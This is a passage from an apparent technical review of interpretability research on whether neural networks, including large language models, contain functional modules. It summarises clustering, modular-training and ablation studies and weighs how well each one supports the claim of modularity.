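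The project fed four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code to two of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. It checked whether texts of the same kind produced activations pointing in similar directions. They did to some extent for papers and code, but hardly at all for news articles. The project did not run a removal test, and it found no strong evidence for or against modules. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because texts with similar words can produce similar activations in a network without modules.

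Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, went further by checking what the groups did. They studied two of Google's language models, Switch Transformer and T5. Some layers of Switch Transformer consist of separate blocks of neurons called experts, and each token passes through only some of them. T5 has no experts, so Zhang and colleagues divided the neurons in each layer into 16 groups, using an existing method based on correlations between neurons. They then scored how well each neuron's activation predicted the answers to 576 yes-or-no problems, which covered word senses, factual claims and tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

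If the grouping were unrelated to function, the best neurons for each problem would be spread across the groups at random. In Switch Transformer, the rate at which experts stood out from chance was 0.219 for tasks, but only 0.003 when Zhang and colleagues grouped the same neurons at random. For word senses the rates were 0.354 and 0.226, so random grouping produced most of the effect. Presumably some neurons predict many word senses well, and any group that contains them looks specialised.

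Disturbing the 3% of experts most specialised in a function reduced performance on that function nearly to chance, and did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually specialised neurons. This is good evidence that the groups matter for those functions. A double dissociation would also require each function to survive when another function's experts are disturbed. Zhang and colleagues also found that the experts' functions had largely settled after about 15% of training, while those of single neurons took about 75%.

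Larger groupings have given weaker results. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, clustered whole weight matrices of three related models (Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna). They pruned each model separately for each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded how much of every matrix survived. They used ChatGPT to list the skills each question required. They then linked two matrices strongly if both mattered for the same skills, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the matrices into communities.

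The communities differed in their mix of skills, but skills that psychologists would group, such as those involved in memory, did not cluster together. Bhandari and colleagues tested the communities by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected data. Training only the community that matched the data changed the weights most, but gave no clear gain in accuracy over training a random set of matrices of the same size. Training all the matrices worked best. The result doesn't rule out functional modules, since one weight matrix may serve many of them, and ChatGPT's labels helped determine the communities.

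Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, avoided labels at the clustering stage. Their method, ULCMOD, divides neurons from all layers of a model and a collection of texts at the same time, and pairs each group of neurons with one group of texts. It searches for a division that maximises

average activation within the pairs × balance of the pairs' sizes

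The average includes only neurons and texts from the same pair, after adjusting for how active each neuron usually is. Without the balance term, the method could produce one huge group and many tiny ones. The algorithm starts from a rough division, then moves each neuron in turn to the group that raises the score most. It does the same with the texts and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

Yu and colleagues tested this method against five standard clustering methods on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It scored higher than all of them, as expected, since it was the only one designed to maximise that score. A fairer comparison used the average activity of each group to predict a text's category. With ten groups in the largest model, a simple classifier was right 75.4% of the time using this method's groups, and 73.4% using those from the best standard method.

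To find out what each group did, Yu and colleagues had language models summarise texts that strongly activated it. This gave labels such as "Algorithmic Programming" and "Writing". With 20 groups instead of 10, "Writing" split into creative, formal and professional writing.

These labels describe the texts a group responds to, and a group can respond to programming texts without helping the model to program. Neurons may fire together only because the things they respond to occur together. Code contains both brackets and variable names, so neurons that respond to each will be active on the same texts. ULCMOD could group these neurons even if they do separate jobs and don't affect each other, and a language model summarising the group's texts would still label it "programming". Researchers would need a double dissociation to confirm the group's function, and the paper's main experiments include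 no ablations.

### Clustering neurons by their effect on predictions

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, combined clustering with removal tests on a large scale. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. For each prompt, they estimated every MLP neuron's influence on the predicted next token by multiplying its activation by the sensitivity of the prediction to that activation. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer and linked pairs that appeared together more often than expected by chance, given each neuron's own frequency. Each link measured only this excess. A clustering algorithm then found groups of up to 128 neurons.

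Each group had to pass three tests on ten million further prompts. Removing the group had to change the prediction substantially. Keeping the group but removing almost all other MLP neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction nearly intact. Removing both the group and those other neurons had to change the prediction, because otherwise a group could pass the second test in layers that did not matter for the prompt.

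One group of six neurons, in six different layers, makes the model continue the word "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Without them, the model's first choice to continue "Diagnostic services play an" changes from "essential" to "crucial". On a random sample of prompts ending in "an", the model's first choice had an average probability of 0.57. Removing the six neurons changed this probability by 0.42 on average, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. When Shilov and colleagues kept only these six and four neurons that are influential on most kinds of text, removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the change was only 0.08. The group is also specific to "an", which ended 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the group's full version passed the tests.

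This is much closer to a functional module than a cluster of weights or co-active neurons. Other groups handle plural endings, closing brackets, addition and copying a name from earlier in the text. But together the groups accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of the new prompts, and of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues suggest that their method misses some groups and that other computations may not depend on small sets of neurons.

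A group like this also lacks a narrow interface. The six neurons are mostly redundant, so removing any one of them does almost no damage. Each writes to the residual stream in a different layer. Knowing which neurons belong to the group therefore does not identify a single place where a probe could read everything the group passes on.

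## Experiments on networks built to be modular

Researchers use clustering algorithms to look for modules in a trained network. They can also build structural modules into a network, train it, and test whether each module learns a separate function. Because they control the structure, they can change one condition at a time and find out which conditions are enough to make modules specialise. These experiments cannot show that ordinary training ever meets those conditions.

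### Two modules with a variable number of links

In Béna and Goodman's two-digit task, each group of neurons receives one digit and needs to send the other group only whether that digit is odd or even. The first version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), used groups of 100 neurons and varied the number of connections in each direction from one to the maximum of 10,000.

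Neither group learned to name a digit on its own, so it is not obvious how to measure what a group has specialised in. Béna and Goodman used three measures and checked whether the results agreed.

For the retraining measure, they froze the trained network and trained a new output layer to identify one of the two digits from one group's activity. A specialised group should do well on its own digit and badly on the other. The simplest form of this test was useless because a new output layer did very well even when the group's internal connections were random and untrained. The activity still held enough information about the original image. They therefore added a layer of five neurons between each group and its output, and retrained only the connections after it. This layer could carry the identity of a digit but little else about the image.

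For the weight-mask measure, they kept all weights fixed and searched for the 5% that were best at recognising one digit. If the groups are specialised, nearly all of these weights should lie in the group that sees the digit. This search can find working subnetworks even in a random network, so they confirmed that the subnetworks it found in trained networks performed substantially better.

The correlation measure was how similar the group's activity remained when one digit changed and the other stayed fixed. A specialised group should react little when only the other group's digit changes.

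Each measure gives a score between −1 and 1:

specialisation = (own digit − other digit) ÷ (own digit + other digit)

For example, if 90% of the weights selected for each digit are in the group that receives that digit, the weight-mask score is (0.9 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8.

When measured by retraining or by correlation, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between modules were present (fewer than 100 in each direction). When measured by weight masks, it rose substantially once fewer than about 11% were present. A network could show almost no specialisation even with a modularity score Q of 0.35, out of a maximum of 0.5.

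The version published in 2025 replaced the weight masks with ablation. Béna and Goodman trained one output layer to name the digits from both groups' activity, then blanked out one group and recorded which digit the network named less accurately. The groups were smaller, but the pattern was the same. Accuracy on the main task increased with the number of connections, so ordinary training does not discourage the extra connections. A researcher who finds moderately separate groups in a trained network therefore cannot infer that they do different jobs. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear modules, also starts from the premise that a modular design does not guarantee specialised modules.

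Specialisation depended on more than sparse links. It weakened when the two digits were often the same, since a group could then predict the other digit from its own. It was stronger when the two inputs came from separate sets of letters. When both groups received both inputs, group size mattered most, and the groups specialised once a single group was too small to recognise both digits. This constraint is absent in a network with many more neurons than its task requires.

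The design of the output also mattered. When each group had its own output and the more confident one gave the answer, one group often made all the decisions while the other supplied context. The deciding group had to know both digits, so it scored as unspecialised. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is arguably a specialisation too. Their measures can detect a division of labour by digit but not one by role, and any test for functional modules can similarly miss divisions its designers did not think of.

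Specialisation also changed while the network was running. Groups with many connections lost much of their specialisation as soon as they began to communicate. It kept falling if the images were noisy, so that every time step brought new information. When only one digit had appeared, even the group that could not see that digit began to specialise in it. A probe on one of these groups would therefore give different results at different time steps.

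### Training a network to divide

Béna and Goodman decided the number of links before training. Another approach allows every link but penalises those that run between modules.

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, first tried to cluster ordinary networks. They adapted Filan and colleagues' spectral clustering to divide a layer's input and output neurons into matching groups, and measured how much of the connection weight stayed inside the groups. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, an expanded version of the paper, squared the weights so that positive and negative ones could not cancel:

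C = squared weights inside clusters ÷ all squared weights

Dividing a layer into k equal clusters at random gives a C of about 1/k. An ordinary image classifier divided into two clusters scored 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Pythia-70m, a small language model, was no easier to divide, but training with a penalty for two passes through the data changed it drastically.

| Clusters in Pythia-70m | Chance | C before | C after |
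|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The penalty enters the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction error − λC

where λ sets how much modularity counts relative to accuracy. Golechha and colleagues simply cut each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, because starting from carefully chosen clusters brought no lasting benefit. The weights then rearranged themselves to fit. The resulting clusters are products of the penalty, and they do not reveal a division that the network already had.

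On easy tasks, the penalty did little harm to performance. Image classifiers reached a C of 0.99 and performed about as well as before. A one-layer transformer with every component fully divided completely solved the task of adding numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. Its encoding of the numbers closely resembled that of an ordinary network, which suggests that it used the same algorithm.

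Splitting a layer into modules may hurt performance on harder tasks, as Golechha and colleagues expected. One reason is superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with its size, so four separate groups of 16 neurons have room for far fewer features than 64 neurons together. Having fewer features makes them easier to search for but limits what the layer can represent.

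The divided networks had smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues pruned each network separately for every class of image, deleting the connections not needed for that class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters than a divided network's (range 33% to 90%). For handwritten digits the average was about 38%. The penalty itself probably explains part of this difference. With four equal clusters, three quarters of a layer's connections run between clusters, and at a C of 0.99 they hold only 1% of the squared weight, so pruning can delete most of them with little effect. An ordinary network with equally many near-zero weights would be a fairer comparison.

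It is less clear whether the clusters specialised, and the claims changed between versions. The 2024 paper tested this on CIFAR-10 by switching off one cluster at a time, then all but one. Some clusters were nearly sufficient by themselves for recognising particular classes. In the 2025 expansion, Golechha and colleagues described one cluster as both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. But they showed these results only for the divided network. Removing an arbitrary quarter of an ordinary layer may also hurt some classes more than others, so the same test is needed on an ordinary network as a baseline. The latest version, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (mentioned earlier), found no increase in task specialisation, and Golechha and colleagues dropped the claim that modular training aids interpretability from its title.

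The language-model results are weak evidence of specialisation. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small with four clusters in its MLPs and reported that most predictions needed only one or two of them, while a model fine-tuned without the penalty often needed three or four. But according to the appendix, they left one cluster on at a time and counted how many of the four failed to give the right prediction alone. A count of one then means that the other three each succeeded alone. All four failed on about 30% of examples in the model fine-tuned without the penalty and about 1% in the model fine-tuned with it. On this reading, the clusters are largely interchangeable rather than specialised. Many of these predictions may also have barely depended on the MLPs. The penalty also did not apply to attention, so information could still cross between clusters there.

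Liu, Gan and Tegmark, in *Seeing is Believing* (2023), penalise long connections instead of choosing the clusters beforehand. Connections in an ordinary network have no length, and shuffling the neurons within a layer leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, as the physics and AI institute IAIFI points out. Liu and colleagues therefore give each neuron a position in space and penalise every connection in proportion to its length, much like the wiring cost in evolved networks. On simple tasks, such as computing a symbolic formula, the modules are visible in a drawing of the network. However, Béna and Goodman note that this work and a similar study both needed an additional regularisation or optimisation technique before modules appeared.

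Gradient routing gives researchers more direct control over which part of the network learns from which data. The network processes every example as usual, but a mask blocks some of the gradients that would update the weights (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., *Gradient Routing*, 2024). To confine chemistry to 50 chosen neurons, for instance, a researcher would let chemistry texts update only the weights of those neurons. Removing the neurons should then remove much of what the model learned from these texts.

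This method requires someone to label the data and choose the divisions in advance. The mask controls only where learning happens, so other parts of the network can still read the 50 neurons' activations, and the module may not have a narrow interface. Other parts could also learn chemistry from texts that nobody labelled as chemistry.

### Limiting what attention can write

Removing connections between modules only indirectly limits the information they exchange, since even one connection can carry a lot if its values are precise. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) penalized the information itself in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens. Attention is therefore the only route between patches until the network averages them at the end to classify the image. The patches are not functional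 modules, but a researcher who monitors every attention head can capture all the information they exchange before that averaging.

Murphy placed a bottleneck after each of the network's 36 attention heads. The head's output no longer goes straight into the residual stream. An encoder turns it into a set of noisy numbers, and a decoder turns those back into an update. For each number the encoder picks a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and pays

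cost = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), between the number's distribution and standard noise, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A number that is always standard noise carries no message and has a penalty of 0, while one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 has a penalty of 2 nats. The average penalty is an upper bound on the information that gets through. Training minimises the classification error plus β times the total penalty, so a larger β penalises communication more heavily.

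Murphy trained these networks on photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy was 69.2% without any attention and 78.2% for an unmodified network, so communication between patches adds only nine percentage points on this task. Allowing about one nat of information for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two points, and allowing about one nat per patch added roughly two more. Over much of the range, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of information communicated. With β at zero, the network with bottlenecks came within about one point of the unmodified network, which suggests that the bottlenecks themselves slightly reduce accuracy.

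At a β of 10, only one head sent an appreciable message, and that message was effectively a single number. For 99% of patches, it carried less than half a nat of information. Judging by the patches with the strongest messages, the head seemed to mark patches that resemble others elsewhere in the image, such as parts of a repeated pattern. Murphy tested this by pasting copies of a random patch into the same image. As the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 and then 64, the message for that patch shifted further in the same direction. Networks trained from two other random starting points also developed a head that seemed to respond to repetition.

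This is good evidence about what the writer puts on the interface, but it does not establish how later layers use the message, because the experiment changed only the image. The number also had no label, so researchers had to infer its meaning from experiments like this one. In some other networks, the designers assign a named concept to each variable in a bottleneck.

The models that are easy to interpret perform well below the unrestricted one. Four heads were active at a β of 4, 14 at a β of 1, and all 36 at a β of 0.01, where most patches also received a substantial message. Increasing the information from 0.1 to 1 nat per patch improved performance by about two points. If each further tenfold increase had the same effect, closing the remaining gap of five or six points would take several hundred nats per patch, far too much to interpret one number at a time.

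Understanding a simple model may not help much with the next one either. The repetition head matched one head in the model at a β of 4 and, more weakly, one at a β of 1, on a measure of shared information. But Murphy found few other strong matches when comparing all four active heads of the first model with the 14 of the second.

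## Switching parts off to find what they do

Researchers know in advance where a network's modules are only if they built them in. To look for modules in a network that came out of ordinary training, they choose a task, find which parts of the network it depends on, and check whether the network can still do other tasks without them. A part can be a weight, a neuron, a link between components or a subspace.

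### Learning which weights a task needs

*Are Neural Nets Modular?*, by Róbert Csordás and colleagues, looks for modules among individual weights. Its method freezes a trained network and gives each weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. Each step draws a random mask that keeps or deletes weights according to these probabilities, runs the masked network on examples of a single task, and adjusts the probabilities to reduce the error. An all-or-nothing mask gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the method computes the output with that mask and the gradient with a smooth approximation of it. A penalty pushes all the probabilities down, so that only the weights the task needs keep a high probability. The final mask keeps the weights whose probabilities are above one half. It doesn't rescale them, because that could turn the network into a different one.

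Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks use different weights for different operations (specialisation) and the same weights each time they perform the same operation (module reuse).

To test specialisation, they trained networks to either add or multiply two numbers and output only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between, so the networks specialised to some extent. When only the addition weights were left, a feedforward network given the signal to multiply added instead. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to produce invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were less separate.

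For the reuse test, a network had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. It received only one pair at a time, so a single adder could have served both. The feedforward network instead learned addition separately for each pair. With only the weights for the first sum, it got all the first sums right but only 1% of the second sums, no better than guessing. With those weights deleted, it still got 94% of the second sums right, but only 20% of the first.

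In another experiment, a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. A new first layer could have undone each shuffle, leaving the later layers unchanged. But the tasks shared few weights until the network ran out of free ones.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is rare because routing is hard to learn. For one adder to compute both sums, it would have to receive both pairs of numbers in the same form, and the network would then have to send the results to different places. In an ordinary network only the weights can move data, and they change its form as they do so. This is a problem for Ruthenis's argument that modules should settle on a shared format, because learning addition a second time was evidently easier for these networks than putting two inputs into one format.

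Attention makes routing easier, but a transformer showed a related problem. Csordás and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on every combination of commands, translating commands such as "jump twice" into moves such as "JUMP JUMP". They then learned masks from a subset in which "jump" occurred only alone but other commands still occurred in combinations. The masks should have kept the weights for any general rules for words like "twice". But the masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump", so the original networks must have relied partly on weights specific to those combinations. The LSTM's mask had deleted almost half of the output weights for JUMP.

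A mask identifies a subnetwork that can do a task, but the full network may not use that subnetwork, and Béna and Goodman found that a similar search succeeds even in random networks. Deleting the weights in the mask and testing what remains gives stronger evidence than the mask alone. Csordás and colleagues did something close to this with image classifiers, by learning a mask from all the classes except one. Accuracy on the missing class fell sharply and accuracy on the others hardly changed, so some weights served only that class. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues had found no such specialisation when they removed clusters of neurons, perhaps because the weights that serve one class are spread over many neurons.

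### Four domains in large language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Pengrui Han and colleagues looked for modules in much larger networks, six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Neuroscientists attribute language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and reasoning about other people to four different networks of brain regions. Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks from these four domains and tested whether the models use different neurons for each.

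Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but need different answers. "The keys on the table" needs "are", for example, and "The key on the table" needs "is". The most direct way to find the neurons responsible would be to copy one neuron's activation from one prompt's run into the other's, see how the answer changes, and repeat this for every neuron. These models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million MLP neurons, so Han and colleagues used a faster approximation called attribution patching:

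1. Run the model on both prompts and record every MLP neuron's activation at the last token before the answer.
2. Measure how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the answer for the other prompt. Compute the gradient of this preference, which is how fast it changes as each neuron's activation changes. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all neurons.
3. Give each neuron the score (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative prompt) × gradient.
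4. Add up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in the task, and select the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each additional unit of activation raises the preference for "are" by 0.1. Its score is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. A neuron scores zero if it responds to plurals but doesn't affect the verb, or if it affects the verb but has the same activation on both prompts. The score is approximate because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and the two activations may differ by a large amount.

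To compare two tasks, Han and colleagues divided the number of neurons selected for both by the number selected for either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, and all six models showed a similar gap. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by their overlaps, without the domain labels, largely recovered the four domains.

They then ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model did another task, by giving those neurons the activations they would have had on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5% when they didn't.

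| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Formal reasoning accounts for about two thirds of the pairs within a domain, so it dominates the overall averages. Nine of its 20 tasks are arithmetic in slightly different formats, which probably makes its tasks unusually similar. If each domain had equal weight, the average loss within a domain would be about 19% instead of 25.9%. For social reasoning, the difference between losses within and across domains was not statistically significant.

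The size of the losses also depends on the replacement values. Activations from the alternative prompt stay within the normal range, but they push the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two neutral replacements. The loss of accuracy in formal reasoning fell from 32.9% to 8.0% with average activations and to 6.2% with zeros. In physical reasoning, it fell from 14.9% to 1.8% and 3.7% respectively. The model therefore keeps most of its ability without these neurons, presumably because others can do the same work.

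Swapping activations between two prompts could miss neurons that several domains depend on. If a task needs a neuron equally for both prompts, its activation is the same on both, so the swap changes nothing and the neuron looks irrelevant. Replacing activations with averages or zeros avoids this problem, and it also did little damage across domains, at most 1.3%.

Specialisation is strongest among the neurons with the highest scores. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Removing these larger sets from Qwen2.5-32B reduced accuracy by 43.0% within domains and 16.6% across them.

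Researchers set the top 5% of language neurons or physical-reasoning neurons to zero and asked the model how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. With those language neurons off, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. With the physical-reasoning neurons off, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions. This is the pattern of a double dissociation, though it comes from a single example.

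### Could the prompts explain the result?

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so the neurons might reflect what the prompts are about rather than how the model solves them. Han and colleagues tested this by applying the same analysis to the smallest version of GPT-2. It got 77% of the language pairs right but only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the three reasoning domains. Random guessing would get 25%, since a pair counts only if both answers are right. GPT-2 scored lower because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts. Its neurons overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6.

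The prompts alone therefore don't produce the full pattern in every network. However, GPT-2 is a poor substitute for a model that understands the prompts but can't reason about them, because it mostly failed to distinguish the two prompts in a pair, and the neuron scores depend on that difference.

Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. They compared each grouping with the four domains, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. Grouping by prompt similarity scored 0.39 with sentence embeddings, which represent a sentence's meaning as a vector, and 0.04 with Qwen's own input vectors.

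A regression by Han and colleagues gave a less clear result. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after controlling for prompt similarity, but the size of the effect depended on the similarity measure. The coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with simpler measures and 0.14 with sentence embeddings. Similar meaning seems to explain much of the overlap, and a better measure of it might explain more.

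These controls also leave out the answers. Arithmetic tasks and some code tasks end in numbers, and several social tasks end in a word for an emotion. The scores come from the last token before the answer, so some of the shared neurons may help produce a certain type of answer without contributing to the reasoning.

### How much modularity is 12.9%?

Suppose each task has 2,000 selected neurons out of two million. With an overlap of 12.9%, two tasks share about 457 neurons, or 23% of each set. With an overlap of 3.0%, they share about 117. Two random sets would share about two. The overlap within domains is therefore far above chance, but two typical tasks in the same domain have more than three quarters of their selected neurons not in common. A domain is more like a group of partly overlapping sets than a single block of neurons that all its tasks use.

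These sets have no obvious interface. Neurons for all four domains lie in the same middle and late layers, and the early layers contain additional language neurons. Han and colleagues suggest that the early neurons parse the text and pass the result to the reasoning systems, but they didn't trace the link. They also suggest that modules form because they keep different computations from interfering with each other, both when the model runs and when it learns. That would explain how ordinary training could produce modules without a penalty on connections, but the experiments don't test this explanation.

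Earlier searches gave more mixed results. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from neuroscience called a functional localiser. Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences with its activity when they read strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 of each, recorded the activations after every transformer block, and selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with made-up words.

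Models without these units produced gibberish when asked to continue "The quick brown fox", while models that had lost the same number of random units still produced "jumps over the lazy" and usually "dog". Performance on language tests fell in all ten models that AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated. Similar localisers for reasoning and social inference were less successful. Removing the units they selected did more damage than removing random units in only three of the ten models for reasoning and four for social inference.

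Even the language result may have another explanation. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activation is likely to select these neurons, and even storing their values imprecisely severely damages a model. Setting them to zero may therefore destroy the model's language ability because it destroys almost all of the model's abilities.

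*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) later tested the reasoning and social localisers on a larger scale, in 11 language models and five models that also process images. The social localiser contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about misleading photographs, and the mathematics localiser contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. Removing the selected units did no more damage than removing random ones. On a test of mathematical problems, removing the units with the lowest activation did the most damage. Removing the mathematics units also harmed performance on the social tests more than removing the social units did, which is the opposite of a dissociation.

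Jamaa and colleagues suggest that their small sets of prompts may be partly responsible. Another likely reason is that a localiser selects units by their response, without checking whether the response affects the output. Attribution patching does check this, using the gradient, which may be why Han and colleagues got clearer results for reasoning.

Hanna and colleagues also considered effects on the output, but studied connections between components instead of single neurons. They worked with five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of their ten tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five required facts or reasoning, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance when every connection outside it carried activations from an altered prompt.

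Overlap barely separated circuits for the form of language from circuits for facts or reasoning. The median overlap was 0.15 between two circuits for form, 0.11 between two circuits for facts or reasoning, and 0.11 between one circuit of each kind. But when Hanna and colleagues used a circuit for one task to perform another, circuits of both kinds did better on other tasks of their own kind than on tasks of the other kind. Both results can hold because overlap counts every connection equally, while performance may depend mostly on a few important ones.

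Han and colleagues may have found a larger gap because they worked at a finer level of detail. Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP layer as a single component, so two tasks can share a connection even if they use different neurons in that layer. This raises the overlap between unrelated tasks. Hanna and colleagues' second group of tasks also mixed several kinds of reasoning that Han and colleagues separated.

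### Modules in subspaces

Searches for special neurons miss modules that are spread over all of them. Saha and colleagues looked for these with a matrix Q, which turns a layer's activations into new coordinates and divides them into three blocks:

Q × activations = [coordinates for task A, coordinates for task B, residual]

They allowed Q three degrees of freedom:

- **Permutation:** Q can only reorder the neurons, so each block is a group of neurons.
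- **Rotation:** Q can also mix the neurons but has to preserve all lengths and angles, so the blocks are perpendicular subspaces.
- **Bounded linear map:** Q can be any invertible matrix, as long as it doesn't stretch some directions too much more than others. The blocks then don't have to be perpendicular.

Suppose two tasks each use one direction in a plane, and the two directions are 60 degrees apart. A rotation can't line up both directions with the axes, which are 90 degrees apart, because it preserves the angle between them. A more general linear map can change that angle and so give each task its own coordinate.

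To find Q for recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained it together with two linear readouts, one of which had to perform task A from the first block and the other task B from the second. They then ran the original network. At every time step, they converted its activations into the new coordinates, set one block to zero, converted the result back and let the network continue. They measured the outcome with a double-dissociation index:

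index = smaller of the two intended losses − larger of the two unintended losses

A negative result counts as zero. In one experiment, networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, plus a signal specifying which to report.

| Subspace removed (bounded linear map) | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
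| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses average 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the unintended losses average 3.6 and 2.6. These averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. This is a strong result because random guesses are right half the time, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37. Groups of neurons and rotations both gave an index near zero in these networks.

The laboratory-task networks from the first section are a less extreme case, since rotations alone raised their index from 0.00 to 0.37. Bounded linear maps raised it to 0.47, while a more thorough search for groups of neurons reached only 0.08. These networks used the tanh nonlinearity, which keeps activations between −1 and 1. During training, Saha and colleagues kept whichever version of Q did best on an approximation of the index. This may inflate the results slightly, although they computed the final index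 on new trials.

Removing the residual lowered performance on the motion and colour tasks by about 15 percentage points each, so both rely on something in it. These networks therefore consist of two specialised subspaces and a shared remainder, and probes on the two subspaces would miss whatever the remainder contributes.

The motion and colour networks also show that a probe can decode a signal well from a direction the network barely needs. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal, and another for colour. Each direction explained about 77% of the variance, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The index levelled off only when each subspace had about 15 to 20 dimensions. A one-direction probe would have decoded the motion signal well but missed most of what the decision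 depended on.

### Does the map create the separation?

An invertible map can give separate coordinates to almost any two small subspaces of a large space, because such subspaces almost never share a direction. Separate coordinates are therefore weak evidence of modules. The losses after ablation are better evidence, but they could still result from searching through so many possible maps.

Saha and colleagues tested this on the motion and colour networks. Their trained maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The random maps are an easy comparison because they weren't fitted to anything. The maps trained on shuffled answers are a better one, though shuffling leaves no real pattern for the search to find.

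Overlapping pairs of tasks are a harder test, because the search can use real structure in both. In one pair, the tasks were comparing two stimuli shown together and comparing two stimuli shown with a delay between them. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for overlapping pairs never exceeded about 0.05, which is good evidence that a bounded linear map can't separate arbitrary pairs of tasks. Zeroing a subspace can still produce misleading results, as discussed in the section on validating probes.

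The evidence for vision and language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style, and syntax and semantics, "dissociate under subspace ablation". But their main experiments on these models measure retrieval, and they describe tests of behaviour as a next step.

For vision models, they redrew photographs in the styles of different paintings and trained Q to separate a picture's content from its style. They then looked up each picture's nearest neighbours in the two subspaces. In the transformer Swin-Base, with a linear map, neighbours in the style subspace shared the picture's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace, which shared its content five times as often as the style neighbours did. With groups of neurons, both ratios were close to 1. Most other vision models gave similar results, but the ResNet family did not separate style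 well.

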